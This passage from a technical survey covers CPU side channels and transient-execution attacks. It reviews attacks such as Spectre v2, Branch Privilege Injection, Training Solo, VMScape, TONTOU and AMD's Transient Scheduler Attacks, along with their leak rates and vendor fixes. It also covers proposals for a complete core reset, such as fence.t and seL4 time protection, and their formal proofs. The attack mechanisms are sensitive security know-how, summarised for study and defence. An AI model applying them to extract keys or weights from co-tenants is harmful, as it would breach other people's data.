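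Results on the Arm chips were mixed. On the Cortex-A53, invalidating the branch predictions gave both cases the same median time of 202 cycles, but their fastest times still differed, at 150 and 156 cycles, and the channel still leaked half a bit. Ge and colleagues do not explain why. On the Cortex-A9, the channel practically disappeared, but they had also turned off branch prediction on that chip, so the result is poor evidence that the invalidation command works.

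On Skylake, flushing the TLB alone reduced the TLB channel only from 2.5 to 2.2 bits. Ge and colleagues presume that traces left in the data cache kept the channel open. The TLB is a cache of the page tables, which hold all of a program's address translations in main memory, and Intel processors also keep parts of those tables in the data cache. After a TLB flush, the receiver has to look its translations up again, and the time this takes can depend on what the sender left in the data cache. Flushing the caches too, along with the other resets, cut the channel to 0.11 bits, which fits this explanation. Ge and colleagues think a channel of that size would be hard to exploit.

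All these figures come from two programs cooperating on a nearly idle machine. A Trojan could use Skylake's branch history to send a 256-bit key in about half a second, but Ge and colleagues did not try to steal a key from an ordinary program. Their results therefore show only that the resets were incomplete on these chips, which are now more than ten years old.

### The barriers that followed Spectre

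Spectre v2, published in 2018, uses leftover branch predictions to read a victim's memory. It exploits indirect branches, which are jumps whose destination the program looks up as it runs. The processor predicts the destination from earlier jumps, so an attacker can train the predictor to make the processor briefly run the wrong part of the victim's own code. If that code loads a secret and uses it to choose a memory address, the access leaves a trace in the cache that remains after the processor discards the work. The attacker can detect this trace by timing memory accesses.

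Vendors responded with several protections. The indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB) is meant to flush the predicted destinations of indirect branches. Operating systems and hypervisors typically issue it when they switch between processes or VMs. It is too slow to use by default each time a program calls the kernel, so newer processors instead separate predictions by privilege level, and the kernel should not use a destination that an ordinary program trained. Intel's version is enhanced Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (eIBRS), and AMD's is Automatic IBRS. Both are also meant to protect a hypervisor from its guests.

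In 2022, an attack called Branch History Injection showed that eIBRS and its Arm counterpart did not separate a program's branch history from the kernel's. Intel first recommended running a sequence of branches on entry to the kernel to overwrite the program's history. Intel's newer processors have hardware controls meant to stop that history from influencing the kernel's predictions.

Documentation does not reliably describe what these features do. *Training Solo* (Wiebing and Giuffrida, 2025) tested them on a range of processors. On AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5, Automatic IBRS stopped the kernel from executing code at predicted destinations, which is stricter than its reputation as AMD's equivalent of eIBRS suggests. On Intel's recent Lunar Lake processors, one control still allowed history-based predictions in the kernel, although the behaviour of its predecessor suggested that it would make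 the kernel ignore branch history.

Ge and colleagues ran an early test of Intel's new commands, using their own method, in *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018). They first repeated their measurements of the older resets on Sandy Bridge, Haswell, Skylake and the Cortex-A53. On all four processors, the resets now closed the L1 data cache channel but did not clear branch history. They then added the first version of Intel's Spectre patch, which worked only on Haswell and Skylake. Intel had soon withdrawn that version because some machines had trouble starting. The patch removed most of the remaining channels but left a small one in Haswell's instruction cache test and a clear one in Skylake's branch history.

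Intel's updated patch closed every residual channel found on Haswell and Skylake. It worked even with the data prefetcher left on, but only together with a flush of the entire cache hierarchy, which can take 12 milliseconds. The 2016 paper's full title includes the claim that there is "nothing you can do about it". For these two designs, that claim was out of date within two years, provided that the system could tolerate the delay from the flush.

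This success may not extend to later processors. Intel claimed only that the patch isolates processes from each other to some degree, not that it clears the predictors, and a new design could provide that isolation while leaving other state in place. The 2025 tests by Oleksenko and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they didn't cover address leaks or one domain training another's predictors.

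### Predictions that outlast a barrier

Several Intel processors kept predictions that the IBPB should have removed. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes the first case, now known as Post-Barrier Spectre. Faulty microcode in the Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores retained some predictions for return instructions, which send the processor back to where a function was called. Wikner demonstrated this with an attack from one process on another. According to Fudzilla, the fault affected Intel's 12th to 14th generation Core processors and 5th and 6th generation Xeon server processors, and also weakened the boundary between VMs. Intel fixed it with a microcode update.

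A fault in the timing of predictor updates caused the next failure. Intel's predictors record a branch's outcome and privilege level after a delay. *Branch Privilege Injection* (ETH Zurich, 2025) showed that if the processor switches domains during this delay, the predictor can store a destination trained by an ordinary program as if the kernel had trained it. eIBRS then no longer stops the kernel from using that destination. Variants of the fault breached the boundary between guest and hypervisor and let predictions persist after an IBPB.

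The ETH team, as quoted in GamingOnLinux's *More Intel CPU security flaws revealed with Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), found that the flaw affects all Intel processors from the 9th generation onwards, and saw predictions pass the barrier as far back as the 7th. Intel released new microcode. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) describes its effect on standard benchmarks as within normal variation, whereas Fletch's *Branch Privilege Injection (CVE-2024-45332)* reports a slowdown of up to 2.7 percent on the Alder Lake generation. The flaw received a moderate severity score of 5.7 out of 10. According to Intel's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Researchers Expose New Intel CPU Flaws* (2025), an attacker needs local access as an authenticated user, a condition that an attacker already running code on the machine meets.

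Wiebing and Giuffrida found that the IBPB, which is meant for indirect branches, may leave predictor entries for direct branches, whose destinations are written into the code. On some Intel processors, two flaws allow those entries to steer indirect branches too. The more serious flaw, which Intel calls Indirect Target Selection (ITS), affects 10th- and 11th-generation processors, among others. The second affects the newer Lion Cove core. Either flaw makes the IBPB ineffective at isolating two processes or two guest VMs from each other.

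The discovery of ITS also shows that a negative result can later be overturned. Wiebing and Giuffrida's first tests found that the flaw did not break eIBRS. After they reported the flaw, Intel determined that it did break the separation between guests and the hypervisor on certain designs. The researchers then confirmed this by reading hypervisor memory on a 10th-generation processor. Vendors responded with microcode updates, new instructions, and changes to operating systems and hypervisors.

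### A boundary without a barrier

VMScape, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers published in 2025, worked even when the barrier functioned correctly. It targets the part of a Linux hypervisor that runs as an ordinary program, often QEMU, and provides the guest with simulated disks and other devices. Linux issued the IBPB when it switched from one process to another, but no such switch takes place when a guest stops and QEMU continues on its behalf. QEMU therefore ran with predictions that the guest had trained (Linux kernel documentation, *VMSCAPE*).

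The ETH paper's abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs*, names AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected. The Linux kernel documentation gives a longer list that includes some Skylake and Cascade Lake processors, Alder Lake and newer Intel designs, and one family from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon. An administrator who relied on early reports about AMD and "older Intel CPUs" could have overlooked an affected machine.

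Linux has since added a barrier before QEMU resumes. The kernel skips it if the guest restarts without QEMU having run in between, which limits the slowdown. When SMT is on, complete protection also requires a setting that separates the predictions of a core's two threads, unless eIBRS already does so.

Protecting QEMU is worthwhile even if it holds no keys of its own. The Linux kernel documentation warns that a program inside a guest might use the hypervisor to attack that guest's kernel, because QEMU can access the guest's memory.

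### Training that happens after the reset

A barrier between domains removes existing branch predictions, but it does not affect predictions that form later inside the victim. Wiebing and Giuffrida's main result is that an attacker can make the kernel train its own predictor, which would work even if the isolation between domains were perfect. The attacker calls kernel functions so that the kernel's own branches produce a misleading history or destination. The kernel then uses the resulting prediction, which isolation allows because it formed in the kernel's own domain.

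Linux lets ordinary programs give the kernel small filters that decide which network packets or system calls to allow, and widely used software such as Chrome and Docker relies on them. A filter cannot contain the code that an attack needs to extract a secret, but its author can use it to influence which branches the kernel takes. These filters made the attack practical, and Wiebing and Giuffrida used them to read kernel memory on recent Intel processors, including Lunar Lake. Intel recommends clearing the branch history after a filter runs, and it introduced an instruction that acts as a branch-history barrier.

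The researchers also considered an attack that relies on coincidence. Branch predictors identify a branch by only part of its address, so two unrelated branches in the kernel can share an entry. In the kernel they analysed, they found 149 branches that an attacker could use as a target. Each would become exploitable if it shared an entry with any of about 39 others, which makes 5,811 dangerous pairs. If a predictor distinguishes 2²² positions and branches lie at random places in the kernel, then the probability that a given kernel has an exploitable pair is roughly

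5,811 / 2²² ≈ 0.14 percent.

An attacker who could reach a thousand machines with differently built kernels would expect to find one or two that are exploitable. The kernel in the study had no exploitable pair, so this calculation gives an idea of the risk to a large fleet but does not describe a working attack. Other processors distinguish more positions, which lowers the probability to 0.01–0.04 percent.

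*TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) examines the time between a reset and the moment the processor uses the cleaned predictor. An attacker can interfere during this gap, which kernel developers had assumed was impossible. Interrupts, which make the processor pause its work to handle an event such as an expired timer, can occur at almost any point, and an ordinary program can set timers that expire while the kernel is working. If an interrupt falls into the gap, the kernel's interrupt-handling code runs and leaves new predictions in the predictor.

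On AMD processors, a protection called Safe RET overwrites the next return prediction immediately before each return in the kernel. On Zen 2, the gap between the overwrite and the return is only six bytes of instructions. Trujillo and Yan still timed interrupts to arrive in that gap, and combined them with an older attack that lets the attacker choose the predicted destination. In about 2 percent of attempts, the interrupt arrived in the gap while the attacker also controlled the necessary register values. That was enough to read arbitrary kernel memory with the latest Linux protections turned on.

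Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) describes the gap as big enough to break the protections completely, which is fair for Zen 2 but less well supported for other processors. On Intel chips, Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions in a kernel module they had written, but did not build a complete attack. They think one is realistic because earlier research had found suitable code in the Linux kernel. On Zen 4, their standard test caused no wrong predictions.

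The vendors disagree about whether this needs fixing. AMD told the researchers that it plans a kernel patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour but considers a fix unnecessary, because exploiting it in practice "depends on many factors". Arm, whose processors use similar protections, replied that it does not actively protect against this class of leak.

On AMD processors, the kernel could overwrite the return prediction a second time when an interrupt ends. On older Intel processors, the same approach may make the wrong prediction easier to reproduce. The usual remedy on those processors sets the branch history to a fixed value, so every interrupt would end with the same history and the processor would select the same predictor entry each time. Based on the description of Intel's newer history barrier, Trujillo and Yan expect it to avoid this problem.

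### Leak rates

The fastest of the 2025 and 2026 attacks is about 3,000 times faster than the slowest. Fletch gives the rate for Branch Privilege Injection, and Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* quotes the VMScape paper. The other figures come from the researchers' own papers.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Measured on | Leak rate | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch Privilege Injection | Program to kernel | Intel Raptor Lake | 5.6 KiB/s | Microcode |
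| Training Solo, branch history | Program to kernel | Intel Tiger Lake and Lunar Lake | 1.7 KB/s | History barriers |
| Training Solo, ITS | Program to kernel | Intel Comet Lake and Rocket Lake | 15–17 KB/s | Microcode and kernel changes |
| Training Solo, ITS | Guest to hypervisor | Intel 10th generation | 8.5 KB/s | Microcode and hypervisor changes |
| VMScape | Guest to QEMU | AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes/s | IBPB before QEMU resumes |
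| TONTOU | Program to kernel | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes/s | AMD kernel patch planned |

Even a low leak rate can expose a small secret. *VMScape* reports extracting a disk encryption key in 772 seconds, including the time to locate it. OODA Loop's *VMScape* gives about 18 minutes for the same demonstration. At 32 bytes a second, reading out a 256-bit key takes one second, so nearly all of the time went into search and preparation.

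Before Trujillo and Yan could read anything useful, they had to find where Linux had placed its kernel in memory, which took a median of about nine minutes. They then searched for the file that holds the password hashes. A run took 18 minutes on average, and they found the file in five of ten runs. They read known test data with about 92 percent accuracy.

These rates cannot be compared directly with the capacities from 2016. Skylake's branch history channel carried 500 bits (about 62 bytes) a second, nearly twice VMScape's rate, but only data that a cooperating sender put into it. VMScape extracted a key from a program that was running normally.

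## What a complete reset would require

Most of the fixes described so far closed a single leak after researchers had found it. Since 2018, Ge, Yarom, Heiser and their colleagues have argued for preventing all such leaks in advance, by leaving no state through which one domain's work could affect another's speed. They conclude that operating systems cannot do this until processors offer a complete reset.

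### Why software alone is not enough

The argument's premise is that any state that depends on one domain's work and affects another's speed is a potential leak. To rule out a leak, the system must either partition the resource that holds the state or reset the resource to a condition that does not depend on its history. This is hard to dispute if the goal is no leakage, but an operator who can tolerate a small leak may manage with less.

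Software cannot partition a core's L1 caches, TLB or branch predictors, so it has to reset them, but much of a core's state has no reset command. Without a command, software can only try to overwrite the old state. Wistoff and colleagues had the operating system on a CVA6 core read enough of its own data to fill the L1 data cache on every switch. Leakage fell only from 1.63 to 1.17 bits per symbol, and a switch took about 40,700 cycles. CVA6 replaces cache entries almost at random, so one pass through the data misses some of the old entries. More passes would miss fewer but take longer, and still could not guarantee that every old entry was gone.

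The hardware must therefore provide the reset, unless domains never take turns on a core. Ge and colleagues reject that option for public clouds because providers make money by keeping processors busy. A company with very valuable weights might accept the cost of idle processors, but it would still have to partition whatever the cores share.

### Time protection

Ge and colleagues designed time protection to make an operating system isolate domains as far as software can. They built it into seL4 and tested it on an Intel Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex-A9. The system gives each domain its own memory colours, which keeps the domains apart in the larger caches.

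Programs with separately coloured memory can still leak information through the kernel they share. In one test, two such programs took turns on a Haswell core. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver counted cache misses in the parts of the cache the kernel used. This channel carried 0.79 bits per symbol, or 395 bits a second. Ge and colleagues therefore give each domain its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and nearly all its data, in memory of that domain's colours. This reduced the channel to 0.6 millibits, which they consider negligible.

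When a domain's time slice ends, the kernel blocks the old domain's interrupts, switches to the next domain's kernel copy and flushes the core. It then loads the few data items that the copies still share, so that whether they are cached should not depend on the previous domain. Finally, it waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt. If the kernel didn't block the old domain's interrupts, a sender could set a timer to expire during the receiver's turn, and the receiver would detect the interruption.

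The final wait pads the switch to hide how long the flush took. Without padding, the flush's duration carried 1.4 bits per symbol on the Cortex-A9. With the switch padded to 62.5 microseconds, Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a channel. However, in one of their two padded tests on this chip, the bound on apparent leakage from chance was 237 millibits, so the test could have missed a fairly large leak.

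Colouring also stopped an attack between cores. A spy program had been able to follow a decryption program's use of its secret key by watching the last-level cache. After Ge and colleagues gave the two programs different colours, the spy program could no longer detect any of the decryption program's activity.

On Haswell, switching away from a domain took at most 0.5 microseconds without protection and 30 microseconds with time protection, before padding. Flushing the entire cache hierarchy raised this to 271 microseconds. If domains switch every 10 milliseconds, 30 microseconds is 0.3 percent of the time. Programs also lose part of the cache. With padding on, one benchmark ran 5.5 percent slower with half the cache and 0.4 percent slower with three-quarters of it. On the Arm chip, a benchmark with half the cache ran 2 percent faster because the competing program could no longer push out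 its data, but messages between programs took 13 to 15 percent longer.

Two gaps remained on Haswell. The processor had a command to flush every cache but none to flush only the L1 caches, so the kernel displaced their contents by reading through a buffer and running a chain of jumps. This took about 25 microseconds and relied on undocumented replacement rules. The more serious gap was the 50-millibit L2 channel described earlier, caused mostly by the data prefetcher, which the operating system could turn off but had no command to clear. With 1-millisecond slices, the channel would carry 25 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

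### Three versions of fence.t

RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may implement and extend, so Wistoff and colleagues could add the missing instruction to the CVA6 core. Their instruction, fence.t (short for temporal fence), clears state in the core and can pad the switch to a fixed time. They built three versions of it and tested them with seL4 on a programmable chip.

The basic flush clears the components that attacks usually target: the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors. The extended flush also clears smaller components that Wistoff and colleagues identified after the basic flush left a leak. These include the random-number generators mentioned earlier, the records used to choose which TLB entry to replace, and the arbiters that select which waiting memory request goes first.

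The third version, microreset, needs no list of components to clear. It needs a list of what to keep, which is the architectural state: the information that programs can see and must find unchanged, such as the contents of registers. Microreset erases everything else in the core, in six steps:

1. Save the address of the next instruction.
2. Write modified data in the L1 cache back to memory.
3. Wait for outstanding memory requests to finish, and accept no new ones.
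4. Overwrite the memory arrays that have no reset input, such as those in the caches.
5. Clear every flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit) that does not hold architectural state.
6. Continue from the saved address.

The table gives results, in millibits per symbol, for the version of CVA6 that passes each write on to the next cache immediately. The 95 percent bound for chance is in brackets.

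| Component tested | No protection | Basic flush | Extended flush | Microreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 1,629 (0.5) | 10.7 (1.6) | 248.4 (10.0) | 21.9 (27.8) |
| L1 instruction cache | 1,891 (0.5) | 9.5 (1.4) | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
| Data TLB | 378 (0.1) | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch target buffer | 3,611 (0.1) | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
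| Branch history | 3,933 (0.4) | 137.4 (160.5) | 161.0 (160.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The extended flush cleared more components than the basic flush, but the data cache leaked more. Wistoff and colleagues think this was mainly because the extra clearing removed noise that had hidden another channel. At 500 symbols a second, a channel that leaks 248 millibits per symbol would transmit a 256-bit key in about two seconds.

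Besides the unevenly timed flush signal described earlier, the researchers found a second cause, a late response to a memory request. If a program requests data that is not in the L1 cache just before fence.t starts, the circuit that handles cache misses holds the request until the cache has finished flushing, and then serves it. The core discards the response, but by then the response has changed state that fence.t had already reset. The change depends on the request, and therefore on the previous program.

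Clearing more components would not reliably prevent this, because the altered state had already been cleared once. Designers would have to anticipate every event that could still be under way during the flush. Microreset avoids the problem by waiting for outstanding requests to finish before it clears anything. It then holds the clear signal for 16 cycles so that the signal reaches the whole core. It therefore depends on the order of its steps as well as on how much it erases.

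Wistoff and colleagues report that microreset closed every channel. In one test on a second version of CVA6, which keeps modified data in the L1 cache, they measured 13.5 millibits, slightly above the bound of 13.4. One result above a 95 percent bound is unsurprising in ten tests. The high bounds are a bigger limitation, because a real channel of, for example, 100 millibits could go undetected in the branch target buffer test. The case for microreset therefore depends more on how it works than on these measurements.

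### What the reset costs

A flush without padding can increase leakage. On the version of CVA6 that keeps modified data in the L1 cache, before Wistoff and colleagues added fence.t, a spy could learn 1.3 bits per symbol by timing the switch. With fence.t but no padding, the spy could learn 7.3 bits, because the flush took longer when the Trojan had modified more data. Padding reduced the leak to 1.4 millibits, below the bound of 1.6 millibits.

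The longest measured switch took about 21,755 cycles, so the researchers padded every switch to 22,000. Writing back and invalidating the data cache took 18,646 of those cycles, while clearing the flip-flops took only 16. In a separate benchmark, a switch took 22,450 cycles with microreset and 22,402 with either flush, so erasing everything takes hardly longer than erasing only the listed components.

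At 1 GHz and 100 switches a second, fence.t takes up about 0.2 percent of the processor's time. In an earlier version of their paper, Wistoff and colleagues assumed 1,000 switches a second and calculated 2.1 percent. A set of standard benchmarks ran 0.7 percent slower on average with 100 switches a second, which also includes the time programs need to refill the caches and retrain the predictors.

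The changes enlarged the core by 0.4 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.13 percent, which matches the fence.t controller alone (1,600 of 1.2 million gate equivalents).

### What the formal proof establishes

Because measurements cannot prove that no leak exists, Buckley, Sison and colleagues look for a mathematical guarantee in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. An obvious difficulty is that nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly which memory accesses a processor makes, or in what order. They therefore overestimate. For each domain d, they record a set TA of all the addresses that the kernel might touch on its behalf, and require that

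physical addresses of TA ⊆ memory assigned to d.

They then consider every possible sequence of accesses within that set, so the actual order does not matter. They also make the worst-case assumption that a running domain can leave secrets anywhere in the core's internal state and that only the flush removes them.

Their main theorem is that if an operating system already keeps domains' data confidential in the ordinary sense, meets the requirement on TA, and performs the switch correctly, then no secret of one domain reaches any microarchitectural state that another domain can observe while running. They checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step.

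The theorem also needs the hardware to meet several conditions:

- The flush returns all state in the core to a fixed value, and its duration depends only on state in the core.
- Caches outside the core keep colours apart, so the time of an access depends only on addresses that compete for the same place.
- The processor can wait until a set time, and the longest possible switch has a known duration.
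- The accesses that a processor makes depend only on state that the running domain may observe.

If a prefetcher kept its history through the flush, the chip would violate the first condition and the theorem would not apply to it. Manufacturers can use the proof's conditions as design requirements, but someone still has to show that a given chip meets them.

The software side was also incomplete in 2023. The theorem applies to an abstract model, and Buckley and colleagues had made little progress on proving that seL4's actual code touches only the predicted addresses. They also assume a single core without SMT and no communication between domains.

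Even so, the work exposed a weakness in the original design of time protection, which loads the kernel's shared data into the cache on each switch. This does not put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on undocumented replacement rules. Buckley and colleagues gave the domains separate copies of nearly all this data and found that the kernel accesses the small remainder in a fixed order. They then measured the channel through the kernel's code on CVA6 with fence.t. It was 9.6 millibits when the domains shared a kernel and fell to 0.1 millibits, no more than chance would produce, when they had separate kernels.

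### From a small core to a server

The low overheads apply when the processor resets only at the end of a domain's time slice. Some attacks in the previous section, such as Training Solo, work within a slice. Stopping these with fence.t would require a reset on every return from the kernel. At 10,000 returns a second and about 21,000 cycles per reset, a 1 GHz core would spend about a fifth of its time resetting. A system that resets completely between tenants would therefore still need protections within each time slice.

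Colouring is also harder to use on a server. Haswell's L2 cache has eight colours, so Ge and colleagues' set-up allows at most eight domains, each with an eighth of the cache. Domains cannot share memory pages, so two tenants running the same model would each need a copy of its weights in host memory. Servers also often use 2 MiB pages to reduce TLB misses. With pages that large, Haswell's 16-way, 8 MiB last-level cache has only a quarter of a colour by the formula S/(wP), so the operating system cannot divide it by choosing pages and would need hardware partitioning.

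Contention is a separate problem. Within a core, it can be prevented by turning SMT off or giving all of the core's threads to one domain. Contention on the memory bus, which all cores share, is harder to prevent. An Intel feature limits each core's memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues consider its limits too approximate to stop a covert channel. For programs that might contain a Trojan, they assume that all cores work for the same domain at any one time. In their cloud scenario, they ignore the bus because they knew of no side-channel attack that used it on real hardware and thought one unlikely. Ignoring the bus is reasonable for an ordinary co-tenant, but not for a compromised program that has no easier way to send the weights out.

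The most uncertain step is extending the reset from CVA6 to a server core. CVA6 executes instructions in program order and keeps its architectural state in a few clearly separate places. Server cores reorder instructions, and many store the registers that programs see together with temporary results. A designer would have to separate the two before erasing anything. Wistoff and colleagues expect this to take "reasonable effort", but they have not tried it.

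Manufacturers could check the result of a reset on their own designs with the method in *AutoCC*, which formally compares executions to find state that survives a switch between programs and gives the exact sequence of events behind each leak. In four open-source designs, including two accelerators, it found known channels within minutes and also found new ones. It needs the chip's source code, so a cloud customer could not use it on a commercial processor.

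### Adoption up to 2026

RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a Timing Fences Task Group whose charter covers a small extension with a temporal fence. According to the published minutes, the group approved the charter six to one, with one abstention, and then started drafting. Members had asked about alternatives and how timing fences would interact with existing barriers against speculation.

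A timing fence still appears to be only a proposal, based on RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*. Before a specification becomes a standard, the technical committee votes on sending it to the board for ratification. In 2026 the committee approved this step for a server platform and for an extension that keeps instructions and data consistent, neither of which is a timing fence.

Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that mainstream x86 and Arm chips still held state that no documented command could reset. The later Intel and AMD fixes described above each apply only to particular predictors or buffers, so none clears the whole core. Operators who need complete separation on such chips therefore have to keep tenants on separate cores or cut the power before the next tenant runs.

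## When data itself survives: Transient Scheduler Attacks and Skyfall

An incomplete reset can leave residual timing, which reveals only which addresses a victim accessed or which branches it took. It can also leave residual values, which are the data itself, such as part of a key or a few weights, in a cache or an internal buffer after the program that used them has stopped. No program can read these copies directly, but transient execution can expose them.

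Model weights are fairly safe from residual timing. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which normally reads the same weights in the same order whatever their values are. An observer might infer the size of the matrices, or which part of a model a prompt used, but would learn little about the weights' values.

Well-written encryption software hides its key in a similar way. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported attacks on the stack engine, a circuit that tracks the position of a program's temporary data. In response, AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) repeated the standard advice to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same steps whatever the secret is, and to avoid memory accesses and branches that depend on secrets. This advice does not help when the processor leaks the values themselves, because even a carefully written program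 has to load its key into the processor to use it. Weights that pass through a CPU unencrypted are exposed in the same way.

The best-known leaks of data values on Intel processors are the MDS attacks of 2019, which read small internal buffers. Intel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling* notes that an attacker may find it difficult to target particular data, but may still infer secrets by collecting and analysing large amounts of it. Keys are easier to steal this way than weights, because a key that a program uses thousands of times a second appears in the samples much more often than any single weight of a large model.

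Each place that holds old values may need its own defence. Oleksenko and colleagues found this when they tested protections against Meltdown, a 2018 attack that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. Marking the kernel's memory pages as invalid before returning to the program did not stop the leak. Removing the pages from the program's address translations stopped that leak, but values still leaked from the buffers that MDS exploits. They found no more violations once they also cleared those buffers.

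One flaw in AMD's older Zen and Zen+ processors leaks data but matters little in practice. It lets a program infer data from the circuit that divides floating-point numbers. AMD rates its severity at 2.0 out of 10, partly because privileged code such as the kernel rarely uses floating-point arithmetic. That reason does not apply to a program running a model, which mostly does floating-point arithmetic. However, matrix multiplication uses only multiplication and addition, so weights would seldom pass through the divider.

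### How Transient Scheduler Attacks read old values

Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA) can reach the L1 data cache, a much larger store of data. Oleksenko and colleagues discovered them on AMD's Zen 4 with the automated tests described earlier. They informed the vendors in June 2024, and AMD disclosed the flaws on 8 July 2025. The embargo also delayed their paper, which was accepted for a leading security conference in 2025 but appeared there only in 2026.

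The researchers did not know what caused the leak between VMs when they wrote the paper, and they warned that simpler ways to trigger it might exist. According to TechSpot's *AMD warns of new Meltdown, Spectre-style flaws in desktop and server CPUs*, AMD identified the TSA flaws while investigating a report from Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked.

A core's scheduler decides when a waiting instruction can start. An instruction that needs a value from memory must wait for a load, the operation that reads the value. In a TSA, the load appears to have finished but has picked up the wrong data. AMD calls this a false completion.

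One variant, TSA-L1, results from a shortcut in the L1 data cache. The address of a load determines the cache set, but not which of the set's several places, or ways, holds the data. *SKYFALL* explains how AMD's processors avoid checking every way:

1. The core computes a short hash of the load's virtual address, called a microtag.
2. If the microtag matches the one recorded for a way, the core reads that way without waiting for the TLB to supply the physical address.
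3. When the physical address arrives, the core checks it in full, and discards the result if the data came from the wrong place.

Different addresses can have the same microtag. If microtags had eight bits, for example, about one in 256 unrelated addresses would match by chance. The core then reads whatever the matching way holds, which may be another VM's data. It soon discards that data, but the value has already affected how long the attacker's next operations take, so TSA can recover the residual value by timing them.

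In tests by Oleksenko and colleagues, one VM could infer another's data if both used the same virtual address, even though the address mapped to different physical memory in each. Each successful attempt revealed one bit. Because the attacker chooses the address and the bit, TSA-L1 is much easier to aim at specific data than MDS. For example, an attacker who knew where a program kept its key could target the key directly.

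The other original variant, TSA-SQ, exploits the store queue, which holds data that a program is writing to memory. AMD explains that a load can take its value directly from this queue if an earlier instruction is writing to the same address. If the addresses match but the new data is not yet available, the load may falsely complete with invalid data. That data can come from an older write in a different security domain, so an ordinary program could infer what the kernel had recently written.

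Oleksenko and colleagues think the leak between VMs could have a high impact. AMD stresses that the attack is difficult. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), it says the necessary conditions are typically short-lived, because the processor updates the microtag and the store queue once it detects the false completion. An attacker would therefore have to recreate the conditions repeatedly. They would also need to run their own code on the machine, as a malicious website is not enough.

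Both assessments are compatible with the evidence. The researchers showed the leak between test VMs they controlled, which does not establish how quickly an attacker could read a key on a busy cloud server. A 32 KiB L1 data cache can hold about a thousand 256-bit keys, but only about 16,000 of the billions of weights in a large model, at two bytes per weight.

According to AMD, TSA-L1 does not leak between the two threads of a core because they do not share microtags. An attacker using it therefore has to run on the same thread as the victim, before the data disappears. A reset after the victim runs and before the attacker does can prevent this.

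AMD's mitigation uses new microcode that lets the existing VERW instruction also clear the state that TSA depends on. The operating system or hypervisor then has to run VERW at each boundary that needs protection, for example when the kernel returns to a program or when a core switches between VMs. TechSpot reports that running VERW frequently may slow a machine down, and that AMD advises administrators to assess whether their systems need the mitigation.

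### AMD's correction about Zen 5

AMD originally said that its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to TSA-L1 or TSA-SQ, but it had withdrawn that statement by November 2026. AMD now says they are "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors", according to an advisory from the Xen hypervisor project quoted by The Hacker News.

AMD added a third variant, CVE-2026-0004, which the Xen Project calls TSA-Fill. It may let an attacker who can run code on the system infer data in the L1 data cache.

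For up to 16 months, owners of Zen 5 servers therefore had no reason to turn on TSA protections. Oleksenko and colleagues had tested Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 4 but not Zen 5, so owners could not have learned of the problem from the published tests. But those tests had already contradicted AMD's claim that its processors did not leak privileged registers. A vendor's statement that a design is unaffected is therefore weaker evidence than an independent test of that design.

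The correction does not mean that attackers were using the flaws. When the news appeared on 12 November, neither AMD nor Google had reported any exploitation in its bulletins, and none of the flaws was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who times their own code leaves little for a victim to notice. AMD describes all three flaws as local attacks that need only low privileges but are highly complex, and Google rates the issue as medium.

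The fixes arrived at different times. The Xen Project says microcode for all TSA flaws on Zen 5 had been in the standard Linux firmware collection since 23 September, seven weeks before Google's notice. The main Linux source code also contained a mitigation by 12 November, but Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new variant only in its unstable branch, and three other Debian releases still had vulnerable kernels. AMD says companies with their own servers based on Turin, the server version of Zen 5, need both firmware and operating-system updates for full protection.

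### Why Google told customers to stop and start their VMs

Google had already protected its Turin servers against attacks between VMs, and between a VM and its host. The remaining risk was inside each VM, where a program might infer data belonging to another program or to the guest's kernel. Only the guest's kernel can clear leftover data at those boundaries, because the host takes no part when a guest switches between programs. Customers therefore had to install a patch from their operating-system vendor.

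The patch alone does not turn the mitigation on, because a guest's kernel uses the processor information reported by the hypervisor to decide which mitigations it needs. In November, Google started to update the CPU information that its VMs report, so that patched kernels could turn on their TSA mitigations. Once the update has reached a VM, the customer has to stop the VM and start it again. Restarting only the operating system leaves the VM with its old CPU information, and The Hacker News quotes Google's warning that "Rebooting the guest OS isn't enough."

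The stop and start is therefore meant to give the guest new CPU information. Google had already protected its hosts, so the VM did not need to move to a protected one. The instruction also isn't evidence that leaked data survives a reboot. An operating system reads far more data while starting up than an L1 cache can hold, so it would normally displace whatever earlier programs had left on that core.

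A customer who stops and starts a VM before the new CPU information arrives could end up with a patched kernel whose mitigation is still off. Google does not say how customers can tell whether the update has reached a particular VM. It also lists no interim measures for VMs whose operating-system vendor has not yet released a patch.

Customers who rent a whole Turin server and run their own operating system or hypervisor must install the fixes themselves. Cloud Run customers don't need to do anything, because Google manages the machines. Google had given the same stop-and-start instruction to users of three older generations of AMD servers in July 2025.

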